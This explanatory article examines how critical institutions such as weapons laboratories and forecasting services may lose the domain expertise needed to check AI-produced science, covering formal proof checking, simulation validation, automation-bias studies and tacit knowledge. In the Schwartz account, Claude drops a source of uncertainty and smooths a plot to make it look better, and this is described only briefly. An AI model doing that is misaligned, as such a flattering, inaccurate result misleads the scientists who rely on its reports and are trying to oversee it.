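# Loss of scientific expertise and the ability to check AI's work in critical institutions

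## What is the worry about AI and the loss of scientific expertise?

Scientists in laboratories, forecasting services, regulatory agencies and universities now give artificial intelligence (AI) work that they used to do themselves, such as writing simulation code, fitting models to data and drafting reports. Someone still has to check whether the results are correct and fit for their intended use. The worry is that this checking depends on people who learned their subject by doing the work that AI is taking over. An institution that stops training or keeping such people may lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

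Suppose a weapons laboratory needs to know whether an ageing warhead will still work after a factory replaces one of its materials. An AI system writes and runs a simulation, then reports that the warhead will perform as designed. The simulation's curves are smooth and match the stored data, but they are wrong because the program reuses an equation that holds for the old material but not for the new one. Two designers would have been suspicious of one of the curves, but both retired some years ago. The younger staff, who have never done such a calculation themselves, approve the report.

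That case is invented, but much of its first half has happened, in a field where no lives depended on the answer. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he used only text prompts to guide Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, through a calculation about the strong nuclear force in December 2025. After three days he had a 20-page draft that looked professional, but the formula on which the whole paper rested was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not spot this right away and needed hours to confirm it, but once he named the faulty part, Claude repaired it. In a later plot, Claude also dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and smoothed the curve to make it look better. The paper took two weeks instead of the three to five months he would have needed alone. Schwartz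 had deliberately picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, which an institution that has lost its experts cannot do.

### The argument in five premises

The worry is most serious for critical science: scientific work whose undetected errors could cost many lives or disable an essential public function. Maintaining nuclear warheads is an example, and so is forecasting dangerous storms. For work of this kind the argument goes as follows:

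1. AI output still contains errors that matter.
2. Finding some of those errors takes a domain scientist, meaning a person trained in the subject itself (weapons physics, say, or meteorology) rather than in AI.
3. Much of that scientist's expertise is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, and people keep it up by practice.
4. AI takes away the practice, or takes the place of the people.
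5. Nothing else fills the gap, whether written records or another AI.

If all five hold, some serious errors will get through that somebody would once have caught. But all five have to hold for the same piece of work. For example, an AI that makes many mistakes is mostly a nuisance in a field where every mistake becomes obvious within hours.

The premises can also hold to different degrees. The number of errors that get through is the amount of output, times the share of it that contains an error, times the share of those errors that checkers miss. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes half as many errors as the scientists before it, but checkers who used to miss one error in ten now miss four in ten. Twice as many errors then get through for the same amount of output, and any extra output adds more. But if the AI makes a hundredth as many errors, the institution could lose all its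 checkers and still have a tenth as many undetected errors as before. So one can accept that expertise is declining and still think the change is worthwhile. Much depends on how low the error rate goes, and on whether anybody could still measure it once the checkers had left.

Several scientists made versions of this argument in 2026. Trotta (2026), a cosmologist, fears in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* that students who prompt a chatbot instead of learning to reason will lack the depth they need to supervise AI. People who look forward to automated science have noticed the same problem. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a future in which human scientists oversee research instead of carrying it out, and raises the question of where their expertise will come from. A former US Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense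 similarly argues in Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* that officials who hand their low-stakes thinking to chatbots may get to practise only in emergencies.

Many of the scientists who write about this worry are astrophysicists, and astrophysics is not critical science. Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by the cosmologist Minas Karamanis, concedes that nobody's life depends on the precise value of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Karamanis takes this as a reason to value training people above the results. That reasoning does not apply to a weapons laboratory, which needs trained people in order to get its assessments right. The case for worrying about critical science therefore has to rest on errors rather than on what astronomers feel they personally stand to lose.

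### Three routes to loss, and two ways of using AI

Expertise can disappear when experts leave, or when they stay but lose a skill because they stop practising it (deskilling). Newcomers may also never gain the skill, because a tool did the work that would have taught it to them (never-skilling). In *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish skill decay from impeded learning. They see evidence that handing thinking to AI can cause either, but say the risk depends on how people use it.

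Experts may leave institutions for reasons unrelated to AI. Scientific American's *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear—and unexpected promise* (2026) reports that about 10,000 people with doctorates in science and technology have left the US government since Donald Trump's reelection, and also describes deep funding cuts. AI becomes relevant if managers treat it as a reason not to replace the people who left.

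Never-skilling is the hardest of these losses to see from outside. Karamanis illustrates it with a parable about two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, who each get a year-long project. Alice struggles through hers, while Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Each publishes one sound paper, and their supervisor notices no difference in the weekly meetings, but only Alice can now look at a plot and sense that something is off. Ergosphere also applies this to the Schwartz experiment, concluding that with Bob as supervisor, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known. This is a plausible guess. The experiment had no novice reading the same draft for comparison, and a journal's referee might have caught the bad formula.

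Three economists have turned the same idea into an equation. In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, human expertise is a stock that practice builds up and time wears away. In simplified letters:

change in S per year = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is the stock of expertise, E is time in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on simulated practice. Two parameters lie between 0 and 1: σ measures how closely the simulation matches real work, and γ is the weight given to theory relative to practice. The overall speed of learning is δ, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. Because education and practice are multiplied together, neither can fully replace the other. If W and P both fall to zero, the learning term is zero however long people study, and expertise only decays. At an illustrative fading rate of 5 per cent a year, half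 of it would be gone in about 14 years.

The equation restates the worry without testing it. A test would require measuring γ and d in real professions, and their values surely differ a lot between, say, statistics and metalworking. The term σP suggests a possible remedy, since simulated practice could keep the stock up if it were realistic enough and somebody paid for it.

AI can assist scientists who stay, or it can substitute for scientists who leave or are never hired. Trotta worries about substitution, warning that universities might replace costly doctoral fellowships with cheap credits to run AI agents. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that in September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University ran an AI research system in the background of his talk and told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more.

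When AI assists staff, there is still a person who might catch an error, even if that person slowly gets worse at it or, like Bob, never learns. Substitution immediately reduces an institution's checking capacity, the amount of output its people can examine competently, no matter how skilled the remaining staff are. Early studies in which doctors and programmers did worse after relying on AI are therefore evidence about assistance, and have little bearing on an office whose staff have all been replaced.

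### Why slow feedback makes the problem worse

When a shopping website breaks, customers complain within minutes, and they don't need to understand the code to know that something is wrong. In research, how quickly and easily errors can be found varies a great deal by field. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare mathematics with the search for new materials. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, either accepts the result or returns a detailed error report within seconds. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only a stand-in for the real answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence.

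Errors are often even harder to detect in critical fields. The harm from a drug may appear only after years of use. Forecasters can check their predictions of ordinary weather every day, but they can rarely check predictions of floods that destroy a city. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and outsiders cannot repeat classified calculations. A wrong result in such a field can stay in use until someone needs it to be right. The lack of feedback also makes it harder for experts to develop their judgement, because people learn to recognise suspicious results largely by making mistakes and finding out about them.

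A common reply to critics of AI is that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. Bisht and colleagues answer that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, where peer review, replication and the fear of losing one's reputation catch many individual mistakes. This answer is good for published chemistry but weaker for a classified programme, where only a few people may ever see the work, so each of them matters more.

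Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear most of the risk. Government laboratories have no shareholders, but they still have deadlines and budgets to meet, and they would see the savings on staff long before the cost of any undetected errors.

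### What AI can do in research as of late 2026

AI systems now solve hard research problems, especially in mathematics and programming, where even the most difficult questions have answers that people can check. *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) suggests that theoretical physics and computational biology are likely to be next. In astronomy, according to Sokol, ChatGPT took a few minutes to solve a data-fitting problem that had stumped a research group for years. Robots and AI also run laboratory experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). However, in a survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), 46 per cent of scientists who save time with AI said they spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

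### Who doubts the argument

The usual objection to this worry compares AI to the pocket calculator, which made people somewhat worse at arithmetic but did science no obvious harm. Decoherency's *The Calculator Moment* (2025), a post by an astronomy blogger, defends the comparison as long as its limits are spelled out. The ethicists Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the comparison a useful starting point. 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't* (2026) gives a sharper version: Leonhard Euler worked out the digits of transcendental numbers by hand in the 1700s, but students today aren't asked to do that and seem to turn out all right.

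The reply in the same post is that a student who programs a calculation practises some of the same skills as one who does it by hand, such as stating exactly what they mean and seeing the effects of small details. Checking an AI's output takes those skills too, but prompting is a poor way to learn them because a prompt's effects are hard to predict. A calculator also almost never makes a mistake, so nobody needs to know long division to catch its errors. The comparison with calculators weakens the five-premise argument only to the extent that AI becomes as reliable.

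Cecilia Garraffo, who heads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, objects on different grounds. She told Sokol that astronomers should use whatever tools lead to the truth faster, and that holding back so that people can feel they discovered it would be rather narcissistic. This is a fair answer to people who would miss making discoveries themselves, but it holds only if someone can tell whether the tool's results are true.

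Other doubters expect that as AI improves, its errors will become too rare to matter or it will catch them itself. Karamanis, who has heard "just wait" since 2023, replies on Ergosphere that stronger models will only widen the range of problems on which a human must supervise them. This assumes that models won't become good enough to do the supervising, which is the point in dispute. A better reason for caution, from Catalini and colleagues, is that AI systems may share blind spots, so one system's approval of another's work creates false confidence. When Schwartz had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations, the systems caught one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms. A 4gravitons post suggests that it still makes sense to train scientists, partly because much of how they think never gets written down, but acknowledges that it has no conclusive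 argument for this.

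## What does it take to check an AI's scientific work?

Matthew Schwartz found the wrong formula in Claude's draft because he knew the physics. If the draft had been a mathematical proof written in a suitable computer language, a small program could have rejected it without a physicist's help. Most scientific work falls between these cases, and the checks differ a lot in how much expert judgement they need.

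*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks on an AI's scientific work by strength. Formal verifiers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical measurements. Human judgement and the opinions of other AI models are near the bottom. This is a sensible ranking of how much a passed check proves, but the fields with the most to lose often have to rely on the checks near the bottom.

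### Formal proof checking

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, using commands called tactics to generate the fully detailed proof. According to Lean's manual, a minimal program called the kernel then checks that proof and does nothing else. A faulty tactic or an AI's mistake can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. So people need to trust only the kernel, which is simple enough for others to write independent versions.

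Lean's developers advise taking the same precautions with an unreviewed AI-written proof as with a proof by someone who is trying to cheat. In the strictest procedure, a person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with Lean's kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. This still relies on a few assumptions, such as that the kernel has no bugs (it has had at least one serious one) and that the person wrote the statement correctly.

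The last assumption requires expert judgement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics would notice this. Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

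The Lean code accompanying a paper sometimes proves less than the paper does. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

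With formal checking, an expert can read just a statement and its definitions, which is far less work than following a whole proof. But formal checking is of limited use for a question like whether a warhead will work, because the formal statement would have to contain a model of the warhead, and no proof can show that the model is right.

### Rerunning and recalculating

Rerunning an analysis takes hardly any knowledge of the subject, because the checker only has to run the same code on the same data and see whether the numbers match. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that does this automatically in a clean environment and traces every table, figure and statistic in a paper back to the script that produced it. This should expose invented numbers, but it cannot expose a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

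Even the modest check of reproducing an AI system's run requires random seeds or execution records as well as code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent came with public code, but only 38 per cent came with the necessary seeds or records.

A stronger check is to have a second person or program work out the answer separately, though its strength depends on how independent the second calculation is. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave AI agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate stresses and movements in an object by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could test their code before submitting it. Of 249 wrong submissions, 28.5 per cent had tests that contained the same error as the code. More often, the tests covered too few situations (73.1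 per cent) or checked only for general consistency (70.3 per cent), which plausible wrong answers can pass.

Hamdi and colleagues then gave the coding and the testing to separate agents and did not let the tester see the source code. The estimated probability that all three of three attempts would succeed was 88.8 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for the best single agent. The tester's independence may have helped, but part of the gain may come from better models, because the pair used two stronger models that the researchers had not run as single agents.

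### Verification and validation of simulations

A simulation's code can solve its equations correctly even if those equations don't fit the real world. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls checking the code against the equations verification, which it defines as determining how far a model complies with its specifications, including its mathematical model. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

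Take a metal rod of length 1 whose temperature has settled. One simple equation for it is

−k u″(x) = f(x)

where u is the temperature at position x, k is how well the metal conducts heat, and f is the heating along the rod. A standard way to verify code for such equations, described in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), is the method of manufactured solutions. The tester picks the answer first, say u = sin(πx), and works backwards. The second derivative of sin(πx) is −π² sin(πx), so the heating that would produce this temperature is f = kπ² sin(πx). The tester feeds that heating into the code and compares the output with sin(πx). As the grid becomes finer, the error should shrink at a rate known from theory. For many common methods, halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, and if the error only halves, something in the code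 is probably wrong.

This test uses no measurements from a real rod. If the metal conducts heat less well as it gets hotter, then k isn't a constant, the equation is wrong, and code that passes the test will still give wrong temperatures. Similarly, a simulation that applies an old material's equation to a new material, as in the invented warhead case, could pass every verification test and still give wrong results.

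With AI, reviewers also need to check first whether the simulation describes the requested problem. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, gave three language models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, a widely used open-source program. Depending on the model, 41 to 60 per cent of the input files that ran solved a different problem from the one requested, for instance because a term was missing or a coefficient was wrong. In a subset that the researchers solved and could compare with a reference solution, 56 of 63 faulty files gave results that were off by more than 1 per cent, compared with 6 of 48 files that had passed every check.

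A careful laboratory would probably see lower error rates than these, since each model had one attempt with no feedback, and Song and colleagues ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off. Laboratories should worry more that a faulty input file can run to the end and produce a believable picture. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists this among the recurring failures of AI-written simulation inputs.

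### Held-out data, experiments and plausibility

One way to validate a model is to compare its predictions with data that nobody used to build it. Someone has to make sure that the data really are independent and that the cases they cover resemble the one that matters. NASA's standard uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's output agrees well with the reference. Outside that range, the model is extrapolating. If a model built with data on one material is applied to another, a computer can report how well it fits the original data, but somebody has to judge whether the new material behaves differently enough to make that fit irrelevant.

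An experiment can test the new case directly, if it is possible and somebody can pay for it, but the results need interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues recount that later scrutiny of how it had identified its products showed how much its success depended on trustworthy measurement. It took people who knew about crystals to debate what the robots had made.

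The check that relies most on expertise is a plausibility review, which means judging whether a result could be true. An experienced scientist looks at the size of the answer, what happens in extreme cases and whether a curve bends where it should. This may take only minutes for someone who may have spent twenty years learning how to do it. NASA recommends that training for people who build or use simulations include how to recognise unrealistic results. If experiments are impossible and the data cover only old cases, a plausibility review may be the only way left to check whether the equations still apply to a new case.

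### Does checking take the same skill as producing?

People can sometimes check work that they couldn't have done themselves. For example, finding the two prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits can take computers years, but anyone with patience can multiply two proposed factors and see if they give the right number.

In one example from research, the mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't certain it was correct, and asked Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and, according to a slide presentation by Lean (2026), did so "without fully understanding" it. The team members were still trained mathematicians, but they needed less insight to check the proof than Scholze had needed to find it.

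Laypeople can check some things too. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts whether they would rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and overwhelmingly named these as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. It presumably helped that the evidence fitted into two plain-language documents.

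The AI models that are best at writing code are not always the best at testing it. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing code, with 87.1 per cent of its single attempts correct, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests both accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4 per cent on writing and 82.6 per cent on testing. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code only 54.1 per cent of the time but was third best at testing. The writing and testing percentages measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable, and the two skills may be more closely linked in humans. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking work is just doing it again.

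An error is much harder to find when it is an omission. A reviewer can find an arithmetic mistake in a reactor safety analysis by reading through the arithmetic, but checking whether the analysis leaves out a way for the reactor to fail requires thinking of the possible failures, which is a large part of the original job. The terms that Claude and two other models all overlooked in Schwartz's calculation were omissions of this kind.

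In the easy cases, somebody can say beforehand what a correct answer must satisfy, and testing whether an answer satisfies it takes little effort. Song and colleagues show how much the first condition matters. Because a MOOSE input file lists the terms of its equations one by one, they could write a program that reads the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones. When they deliberately changed the physics in expert-written files, the program flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes and reported the other 27 as unresolved instead of accepting them. But someone has to supply the intended equations. When the researchers took them from a model's own reading of the request, some models "corrected" code that had been right. With the expert specification, the program's report helped all four models tested more than a self-check did.

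In this case, writing the standard took expertise, and comparing the code with it became routine. A single project can contain both kinds of work. Zhang sorts social scientists' tasks by how far people can turn them into rules and how much tacit knowledge they require, and concludes that every stage of research includes some tasks AI can take over and some it can't. Similarly, a junior analyst might be able to check the units and the code in a weapons assessment but not the choice of equation.

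The second premise of the worry, that finding some errors takes a domain scientist, is true in a weaker form than people sometimes give it. The checker doesn't have to be able to do the whole job, but somebody has to know the subject well enough to describe a correct answer and notice what that description leaves out.

### Why a more accurate AI can leave more errors

Skilled checkers also need time. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that an automated research system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours.

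The earlier estimate of undetected errors needs one more quantity, because staff may review only some of the output. If an AI produces N outputs, a share e of them contain a serious error, and staff review C of them at random and detect a share d of the errors in those, then:

missed errors = eN − eCd

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory replaces its AI with one that makes fewer than half as many errors per output. Because the new system is fast and has a good reputation, the laboratory triples its output and halves the number of reviews. The remaining reviewers are less experienced and more hurried.

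| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 2% |
| Outputs reviewed (C) | 400 | 200 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Errors made | 50 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 16 | about 2 |
| Errors missed | 34 | about 58 |

The more accurate AI leaves about 24 more errors in use, even though the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 3.4 to 1.9 per cent. The laboratory may be better off if it badly needed 3,000 analyses, but it is worse off if the extra analyses add little and any single error could cause a disaster.

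In this example, the reviewers' skill hardly matters because they see only 7 per cent of the outputs. Even perfect reviewers would leave 56 errors. To get back to 34 errors, the laboratory would have to review nearly 2,200 outputs at the new detection rate, or find an AI with an error rate of about 1.2 per cent. A manager who cuts C can do as much damage as a loss of expertise, even with excellent staff, though people who worry about lost expertise tend to talk about d.

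In practice, reviewers don't have to choose outputs at random. Pal and Mueller have built software that points reviewers to the papers that most need a closer look. If such a tool made the reviewed outputs three times as likely to contain an error, the laboratory in the example would still miss about 53 errors, down from 58. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that AI errors can be copies of one another. If the same wrong equation appears in forty outputs, whether one reviewer notices it may determine whether all forty errors are removed.

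### How often people catch wrong advice

The detection rate isn't fixed, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. This is called automation bias, and most of the good measurements of it come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the role of experience. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced ones.

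When the AI was wrong, the experts were more than twice as likely as the beginners to get the right answer, but they were still wrong more than half the time. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. The gap also includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so it probably overstates the harm from wrong ones.

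A smaller experiment from 2025 found that experience gave better protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false alarms unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI, but in only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. Each group supplied only 30 such readings per condition, so the unchanged result among the most experienced readers could be partly luck.

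Experience with AI tools, as distinct from experience in the subject, seems to help only a little. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, and by 9 points among 78 who had.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how readily people accept an AI's wrong answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. When domain experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology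 Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting its wrong answer made the pathologist's reading worse in only 12 of those.

People can also be too sceptical of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets did so less often, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. An institution that only told its staff to distrust AI could easily lead them to reject more correct advice.

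### What makes errors harder to catch

The way an AI presents an error can matter as much as who reads it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. When the AI was wrong, they resisted its answer 92 per cent of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time if it had one. Supporting citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing them would make physicians less likely to accept it. Scientific reports are full of references, which could make readers more likely to accept an AI's errors in them.

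Checking also takes effort and time. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that skilled professionals may accept plausible wrong answers when they lack the time to evaluate them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but they were more likely to do so when the AI's answer came early. Institutions may be able to change that timing fairly easily.

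Outside medicine, most of the evidence is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples from their work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's summary, *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). This is consistent with the idea that expertise protects against uncritical use of AI, but the survey did not measure workers' skill or how many errors they caught, so the confident ones may just see themselves as critical thinkers.

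The most worrying result for critical science is that experts may be more likely to miss a problem when the AI they are using has missed it too. Yan Chen and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 mammography readers, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they looked at the images slightly less intently. They did better than before on cases where the tool raised a false alarm. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if an AI wrongly reports that a warhead will perform as designed, or that a drug has no serious side effects, people don't get the hint about where to look that a false alarm would give them.

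## What is tacit knowledge, and how do institutions lose it?

The radiologists who best resisted an AI's wrong suggestions had presumably read much the same textbooks as the beginners, but years of looking at images set them apart. They probably couldn't have written down everything those years had taught them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made such knowledge a subject of philosophy in the 1950s and 1960s, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers but usually can't say which features they go by.

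Riding a bicycle is another common example, because parents teach it by running alongside rather than by handing over instructions. Laboratories depend on the same kind of know-how. An editorial in Nature mentions Western scientists who reproduced a measurement after learning how to grease a thread, a skill few people would look for in a physics textbook.

Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, equations, drawings or code, so anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge is not recorded, and mostly passes between people who work together. If those people stop practising it, or leave before anyone has learned it from them, it disappears even if every document survives.

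### The laser that nobody could build from paper

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, looked for tacit knowledge among physicists building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and it was easy to tell whether one worked. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, and physicists elsewhere then tried to build their own. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people there and at five laboratories in North America.

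Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. One visit was often not enough. A group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

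Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers didn't fully know what made them work. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories. Only earlier experience allowed a scientist at the Canadian laboratory to notice that another group's success depended on a property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. The experts could also worry about details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

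Some of what the published articles left out could have been written down, however. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it too. Laboratories that saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. Collins also allowed that somebody might one day build the laser from published sources. He mentions an American university that was trying to follow a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and that had begun by telephoning the people who wrote it.

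The written record can fall short for several reasons. People may keep a detail secret, leave it out because it seems obvious, or not realise that it matters. Or, like cyclists, they may be able to do something without being able to describe it. An institution about to lose its experts can recover many of the secret or seemingly obvious details by asking good questions and writing down the answers, but this can't capture details whose importance nobody has noticed.

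### How researchers look for it

Tacit knowledge is hard to study because by definition it can't be fully written down, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask experts which rules they follow and note where the experts resort to words like "feel" or "judgement", or they can see what happens when people try to copy something from documents alone.

Neither method is conclusive. Experts who can't state a rule may not have tried very hard, and they may benefit from seeming irreplaceable. A copy can fail because the people making it lacked money or one ordinary drawing. The evidence is stronger when the methods agree, and the best-known attempt to combine them is about nuclear weapons.

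### Could nuclear weapons be "uninvented"?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in every university library. They argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) that this is only partly true, and began with how badly some excellent physicists underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Part of the growth came from production work that Los Alamos hadn't expected to do, but much of it came from practical problems that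 had looked trivial in advance.

Later nuclear weapons programmes had something to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on an American bomb and was spying for Moscow, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Even with this description and Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists needed four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original had taken. Their leader asked for 70 people for the first design centre and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments.

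Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. The British bomb still took five years, again longer than the first atomic bomb. Planners in 1944 had expected an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. In a later case, US officials said China had given Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

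The length of these programmes is weak evidence by itself. Most of the countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. The British team struggled to get skilled staff released from other parts of the government. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if people could learn the skill only by apprenticeship.

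Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had the opposite experience. Its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations with those who had were poor. None of Livermore's tests succeeded until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Livermore had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos's approach, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience either.

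### What designers said about their codes

The more direct evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore. By the late 1980s, weapons designers relied on simulation programs, called codes, of up to a million lines. The designers said that every code was an approximation. According to one estimate, the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent.

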